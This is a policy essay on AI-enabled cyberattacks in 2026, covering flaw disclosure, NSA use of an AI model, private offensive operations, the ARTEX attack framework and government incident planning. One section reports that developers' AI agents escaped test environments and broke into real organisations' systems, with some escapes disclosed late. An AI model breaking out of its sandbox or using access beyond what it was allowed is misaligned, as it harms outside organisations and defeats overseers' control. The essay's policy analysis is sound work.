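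However, an average rate hides large differences between flaws. A public model may find one flaw in an hour, while no current model finds another. Officials could estimate the risk for a particular flaw by running the best available models on the software and counting how many find it. They could also use unreleased models that developers have shared with them, which would give some warning of what the public will be able to find in a few months.

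Disclosure has risks too. An AI agent belonging to the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication and five more within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Many software makers are also slow to produce a fix. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. These problems are a better reason to help makers write patches and get them installed than to withhold flaws from them, because an agency can report a flaw privately without setting a date for publishing it.

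### Whether a lost flaw is easy to replace

Easier discovery also supports an argument for keeping flaws, because an agency that can quickly find another loses little when somebody discovers the one it has been using. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. If others rediscovered 30% of an agency's flaws each month, the agency would need three new ones a month to keep ten usable. That would have been a lot for a team of experts, but it looks easy at Project Zero's current pace.

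AI does not make it pointless for an agency to keep flaws, but it removes much of the reason for keeping any particular one. If the agency can find a replacement in a few days, it loses only those few days by disclosing a flaw. Keeping the flaw also becomes riskier for the public. If the agency held ten flaws at a time, others would learn of about 36 a year while it stayed silent, compared with 6 at a 5% rate. Some of these other finders would report the flaws, but some would use them in attacks.

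Flaws in the best-protected targets are still hard to replace. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found many flaws but never broke into a fully hardened system, so a working exploit for an up-to-date phone probably remains rare and valuable. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when no available model can find the flaw, few people in the agency's own country use the affected product, and the agency needs the flaw for a particular operation. The case is weak for an ordinary flaw in a popular web server.

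A board of senior officials can discuss a few dozen flaws a year, but not thousands. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026), an essay Michael Daniel wrote with Jason Healey, argues that the process must change to handle the many flaws that AI will find. Daniel knows the process from the inside because he was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. One simple change would be to automatically disclose any flaw that a public model can find, leaving the board with only the difficult cases.

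### What is known about the NSA and Mythos

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, and that the NSA could use it to break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in active operations. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* makes the same claim, and neither article includes confirmation from the NSA or Anthropic. The claim still rests on press reports, though it is plausible because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job and Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive operations.

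There is better evidence for a defensive test. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) cites a US official who said the model found flaws in classified systems during an authorised exercise, not an outside breach. According to tportal's Croatian article *Anthropicov AI otkrio brojne sigurnosne propuste u Nacionalnoj sigurnosnoj agenciji*, officials told the New York Times that the NSA ran its tests in a tightly controlled environment and that Mythos identified flaws but did not exploit them. This account is much less alarming than Senator Warner's claim about the same model. The tportal article adds that the June export order cut off the NSA's own access and stopped the tests, so the agency had to negotiate with Anthropic to get the model back for limited purposes.

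If the NSA uses Mythos to find flaws for its operations, many of those flaws will not stay secret for long. Anthropic's partners run the same model on much of the same software, and two copies of one model are more likely to find the same flaw than two unrelated researchers are. Flaws in products that the partners rarely examine, such as Chinese routers, might stay secret longer, though Americans use some of those products too.

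The June order does not specify whether officials must report flaws that the NSA finds during pre-release testing to the software's makers. A developer would probably be more willing to volunteer its model if the government promised to report them.

### Companies that hack for the government

On 12 August 2026 Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), which allows vetted American companies, under federal control, to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. It covers surveillance operations, which secretly break into systems to collect information, and effects operations, which disrupt or destroy systems or data. A federal coordination centre runs the programme and has two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security.

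1. A company passes vetting and signs a contract with one of the two departments, which can require a bond of at least $1 million.
2. The company gathers information about criminal groups from other businesses or public agencies and proposes an operation.
3. Officials check that the target is a criminal group and that the plan does not interfere with other agencies' work.
4. The directors approve the operation in writing before the company acts.
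5. If the company hits an American person or system by mistake, it must stop and report this at once.

The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. Companies therefore do not get a general right to retaliate against their attackers. American computer crime law exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The memorandum appears to rely on this exemption by treating the companies' operations as the government's own.

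The administration argues that companies have scale, speed and capacity that the government has underused. This argument is particularly good when applied to crime, because security companies see attacks on their customers before officials do. Many criminals also live in countries that won't arrest them, so disrupting their servers may be the only practical response. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes the memorandum as part of an effort to deter adversaries but warns that its success will depend on details it leaves out.

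Escalation is the most serious danger. The memorandum excludes a group only if it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction, and officials must assume that it is neither unless clear intelligence proves otherwise. A gang that mostly works for itself but occasionally works for a foreign intelligence service would therefore be a permitted target. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about mistaken attribution and conflict between states. If one approved target in ten had hidden ties to a government, there would be an 88% chance of hitting at least one such group in 20 operations. That government could reasonably blame the United States, since American officials had approved the attack.

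AI agents would make mistakes harder to catch, because one written approval could cover thousands of actions that no official had seen. Just Security points out that the memorandum does not exclude such agents. It recommends safeguards that are modest given July's break-in at Hugging Face: testing agents on realistic simulated networks first, giving operators a way to shut them down, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and telling Congress when an agent exceeds its limits.

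Legal responsibility is also unclear. An American authorisation does not bind foreign courts, so a company's employee could face arrest abroad for an operation that was legal at home. Criminals often work through other people's hijacked computers, so an operation against them might wipe a foreign clinic's server. The memorandum gives the clinic no right to sue the US government and sets up no compensation. The company's bond would not help the clinic either, because the company forfeits it for breaking its contract, regardless of the damage done.

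The memorandum tells officials to account for the government's other "equities" but does not name the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and it leaves the details to a classified annex. A company that finds a flaw for one operation will want to use it again, and under that process's 2017 charter, agreements with private partners can restrict disclosure. The contracts should therefore require companies to submit to its review board every previously unknown flaw they use.

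### Trust in the clearinghouse

An agency that exploits software flaws may also have access to flaw reports from others. The Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps manage Gold Eagle, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A foreign software maker might reasonably fear that the NSA would exploit a reported flaw before a patch was ready.

The backlog of unfixed flaws makes this worse. The agency could use each reported flaw until the maker fixed it, without ever having to decide to keep it. China's rules on reporting flaws to a ministry raise the same suspicion. Researchers who distrust Gold Eagle can stay away, and defenders would then lose the warnings it is meant to provide.

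Excluding the NSA completely would be a mistake, because it has people who can judge which flaws a foreign intelligence service would want. It would be better to publish a rule that bars every agency from using flaws it learned about through Gold Eagle in its operations. An inspector general could enforce the rule by checking who had opened each report. The NSA would lose little, because it could still search for flaws itself and submit what it found to the equities board.

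## Planning for a serious AI-enabled attack

However well governments handle software flaws, some attacks will succeed. A response plan settles in advance what officials would otherwise have to argue about while an attack is under way:

- how serious an event must be before each response starts
- who decides, and who takes over if that person is out of reach
- which outside experts officials can call in, and on what terms
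- how officials reach companies, including at night or when email is down
- how hospitals, water plants and payment systems keep working without their computers

In 2016 the US government adopted a 0-to-5 severity scale for cyber incidents, based mainly on the harm an incident is likely to do. The scale is harder to apply to an AI agent that has entered a network but so far only explored it. A plan for AI attacks could raise the rating by one level if the same method would work on many other targets, and by another if the attack continues without a person directing it. An attack on one small clinic could then get a national response if thousands of other clinics had the same weakness.

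Officials cannot make some decisions quickly enough. The FBI reported in November 2026 that some attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A plan should therefore let a water company disconnect its control system without asking anyone. Officials can still make the decisions that affect many other people, such as whether to ask a cloud company to cut off a group of customers.

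CISA has launched CI Fortify, a programme to help operators keep essential services running during major disruptions, according to IBTimes UK. Such plans also have to cover suppliers, because an attack on a supplier can force a hospital to postpone operations even when its own computers are working. In March, hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry claimed an attack on the medical device company Stryker that wiped 200,000 devices and delayed surgeries, as Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown* reported.

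### The reserve and the council

Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps, a group of outside experts whom the government has already vetted and cleared to see classified information. In an emergency, they would become special government employees, who work for the government temporarily and often keep another job. The proposal also includes faster security clearances, dedicated hiring powers and contracts to bring in extra help quickly.

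Giving reserve members security clearances beforehand would save a lot of time, since waits for clearances have already slowed CISA's hiring. The harder problem is that many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. An OpenAI engineer could explain how OpenAI's agents behave, but shouldn't advise on whether the government should ask OpenAI to switch them off. The company would probably also want its engineer back during the same emergency. The reserve therefore needs plenty of members from universities and security companies, as well as retired government staff.

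The reserve also needs a narrow job. The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Suppose four experts need a week to clean up after each breach. A reserve of 100 people would need almost six weeks to clean up after all 140, and in that time attackers working at the same pace would breach about 500 more targets. Reserve members would do more good by working out how the tool gets in and telling everyone how to block it, while ordinary security companies handle the cleanup.

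Rosen and Covino also propose a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT), which would start work when an AI incident passed a defined level of severity. It would call in members of the reserve to assess the threat and the plans for responding. The memo does not specify the severity levels or give the council power to issue orders. An advisory body is little use in the first three hours of an attack, but over the following days it could help with questions that take longer to answer, such as whether several incidents have the same cause and whether the attackers can repeat them.

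### When companies' own agents broke into other systems

The accidents of mid-2026 are a hard test for the council, because it can't assess an incident that nobody has reported. Hugging Face disclosed July's break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and other developers then disclosed more cases of agents escaping from tests, often weeks or months later and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

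Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, adds Google and Meta to the companies whose models hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the developers' researchers think there may have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer. Agents also reached Australia's Medicare portal, so a plan has to specify who calls a foreign government and how soon.

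The American government was still designing a reporting system months later. In October the White House's new AI task force agreed to develop ways for labs to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Severity levels would help even without a council, because officials could not handle an urgent call about every escape if there really were thousands. A developer could report within an hour when an agent enters someone else's system, and send a monthly list of agents that escaped their test environment but reached nothing important.

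OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research for help with investigations. Johnson reports that critics ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. A good team would include people from both, because the small organisations know how agents behave and the firms know how to trace an intruder. A reserve could supply such a team without letting the developer choose its members. CISA, the NSA and CAISI also warned developers in their October guidance against relying only on other AI systems to watch the models under test.

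### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

ARTEX is free penetration-testing software published in July 2026 by a developer known online as Autumn-27. It turns a plain-language instruction into tasks for several AI agents, which use whatever outside model the user connects. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). Those models are cheap and capable, and the FBI saw no safeguards in them when attackers described the work as testing.

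The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Some of these may belong to honest testers.

The FBI published its notice on 13 November. One campaign it described, against South Korean financial institutions, exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In another case, attackers used a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a backup service, to target more than 2,250 other organisations. News reports differ on whether the attackers got into these organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they did, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says the number refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches. It adds that the notice names no hospital or government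 department that attackers breached using ARTEX.

As a warning, the notice was clear and practical. It told organisations to list everything they have on the internet, including forgotten supplier portals, and to restrict access to cloud controls. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) notes that the FBI labelled it "clear", so anyone could share it. Most of the advice is everyday hardening, which is appropriate. *National intelligence director* (Phillips, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that attackers still mostly target "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

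The FBI's notice was late, however. Criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August, and Amazon's decoy systems had been recording ARTEX agents since 3 October. The FBI presumably needed time to check its figures, but it could have sent a shorter warning in September and added the details later.

Simple clues can also be worth sharing early. The login company Okta and the security company Permiso noticed that AI agents often registered accounts with addresses from the disposable email service mail.tm, according to Hackaday (2026). Four different attack tools, including ARTEX, chose that service on their own. A burst of such registrations is a useful sign that someone has pointed an agent at a website, at least until attackers tell their agents to use another service.

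### The breaches and outages of November

On 24 November, the New York Times reported a breach of a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information, such as news and social media. Volz, Pager and Barnes cite officials who say the attackers exposed no classified material (*US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*). The FBI was already investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, a database of fugitives, missing persons and criminal records, according to Associated Press' *FBI investigating apparent hack of its key national criminal justice database* (2026). Hackaday lists several more cases. All this followed a week of outages, which made it easy to suspect a single campaign.

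| Event | What officials have said | What is suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and intelligence director's office | Critical capabilities and classified systems kept working | Sources say attackers used ARTEX and that early signs point to China |
| FBI crime database | Trump called it "not good"; the FBI declined to comment | The culprit and the extent of the damage |
| Agriculture Department | Hackers reached a system for paying farmers | The culprit |
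| Treasury's financial crimes office | Someone had unauthorised access to a few systems, and the office took some offline | The culprit and what they saw |
| Colorado's app for digital IDs | The attack probably exposed data on nearly 150,000 people | The culprit |
| Outages at airlines, banks, Microsoft and the NSA | Separate maintenance and technical problems, not an attack | Sources blame hurried patching for most of them |

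The public evidence does not point to a single campaign. Two sources told CNN that the intelligence breach did not appear connected to the FBI's, and the Associated Press found no immediate sign of a link between the FBI hack and the outages. Hackaday, citing Nextgov, mentions one other federal intrusion in which attackers reportedly used ARTEX. It was a minor breach at the Defense Department's Cyber Defense Command.

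The case against China is still weak. According to Mint's *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach*, one reason for suspecting China is that the attackers used ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer wrote. But anyone could download ARTEX, and the FBI says many kinds of attacker use it. Investigators may have better evidence they have not published.

The intelligence breach happened several weeks before it became public, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*. The FBI issued its notice only 11 days before the news, so the attackers had probably already got in. If they did use ARTEX, an earlier warning might have helped.

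#### What the outages showed about patching

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress on 18 November that agencies and companies are patching and upgrading their systems more often, which requires taking them down and restarting them. He linked the NSA's outage to patches for PHP, the programming language behind October's flaws, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Another disruption had a different cause. The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that a router installation in Arkansas triggered the nationwide halt to air travel, the longest since the attacks of September 2001. The halt grounded or delayed more than 18,000 flights, according to Business Today's *FBI crime database suffers hacking incident in second major intrusion this year*.

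Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that companies tell customers before they take systems offline for a large patch. This would take little effort and help a lot, because a bank that knows about Microsoft's update can put off its own. If five organisations each picked a weekday at random for a major update, there would be a 96% chance that at least two of them picked the same day. But organisations should not spread emergency patches over several weeks, since attackers can use a published flaw within hours. Mullin also said his department was arranging a call with industry, but he did not say when it would happen or name the participants, whom a plan would already have listed.

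#### Recovery and public trust

The NSA told staff to arrive at staggered times while its network recovered, and a source told The Record that the agency's classified work continued. Colorado did less well. Its app was still offline just before Thanksgiving, and the app's 2.1 million users needed another way to prove their identity or use state services. The Agriculture Department's plan should include a way to pay farmers when the usual system is down, even if the backup is slow and uses paper.

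Officials also had trouble persuading people that the outages were harmless. The Korea Times says the administration struggled to give a consistent message, and Trump described the situation as "fine". Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December.

That is close to what Rosen and Covino's council would do, and it is the best argument for having one. Its experts could have examined the technical records of each outage and published a short finding within days. Outsiders would also have been more believable than Clayton, whose office was among the victims of a breach. But the outages would not have met any sensible threshold for an AI attack, since nobody had found an attacker. The council should therefore be able to start work when the cause of a serious disruption is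 unknown, and stand down if the cause turns out to be a router problem.

### The White House task force and CISA

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Clayton leads. Its other named leaders are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael and the director of the government's personnel office. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If the count began with the announcement, the deadline would be about 1 February 2027. The task force must also look at how companies report AI-related hacks and how the government could respond better under existing law.

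CNA reports that at a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to let infrastructure companies report attacks and flaws without fear of legal consequences. This work is useful, particularly because the law on sharing threat information is due to expire in December. But it is preparation, and someone has to respond if a serious attack happens before the task force finishes.

CISA's absence from the task force makes little sense. Geller reports that one of the task force's jobs is coordinating with critical infrastructure, which is also one of CISA's main jobs. A small group can decide faster, and much of the task force's work concerns consumers and general AI policy. But in an emergency, the task force needs people who know which engineer to call at a water company, and adding CISA's director would be simple.

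CISA's own contacts with industry have suffered. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security closed a council where officials and infrastructure companies worked together, according to *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (Federal News Network, 2025). By September 2026 CISA was setting up a replacement and finalising an incident-reporting regulation (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The law behind that regulation gives operators 72 hours to report a serious incident. Seventy-two hours is reasonable for a full report, but an attacker who needs three hours per target could hit many others in that time, so operators should also send a one-line alert as soon as they can.

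Staffing plans have been contradictory. Mullin said in June that CISA probably needed around 600 more people, according to IBTimes UK. The administration's 2027 budget proposal, from the same month, would cut the agency's funding by around $700 million and remove about 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. Some of those jobs may be vacant, but CISA cannot easily recruit experts while the administration proposes to shrink it.

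Furloughs can leave CISA short of workers even when its positions are filled. During a government shutdown in March 2026, CISA's acting director said 60% of the agency's workforce was on furlough, Semafor reports. CISA could still respond to imminent threats but did little to prevent new ones, and the Stryker attack came in the same month. Congress could exempt all of CISA's emergency and warning staff from future shutdowns, which would probably help the next response more than a new council would.

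Clayton is also standing in as National Cyber Director, so he is in charge of intelligence, the task force and cyber policy. That can speed up decisions, but he could not do all three jobs properly during a major attack. The plan should name a deputy for each role and put CISA in charge of the technical response.

Federal security chiefs are preparing their second government-wide exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The exercise would be more realistic if AI developers and a few water companies took part. The organisers could also forbid email for the first hour to check whether participants have the phone numbers they need.

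### Contacting China about an incident

After Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. It should be most useful for accidents. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the NSA. A quick message with the agent's internet addresses and the time it was shut down could prevent retaliation.

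The channel would help less with a breach like the one at the CIA. A government would deny the attack if it had ordered it, and might be reluctant to investigate its own contractors even if it hadn't. American officials could ask China to help trace the servers without accusing it of anything. But sharing details could reveal how they detected the intruder, so they should decide in advance what they are willing to share.

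Messages about an attack that takes three hours also have to reach someone who can act on them immediately. Each side would need staff on duty day and night who can order a company to stop an agent. Someone on the American side would first have to know that an agent had escaped, and this summer even the developers sometimes didn't know about escapes.
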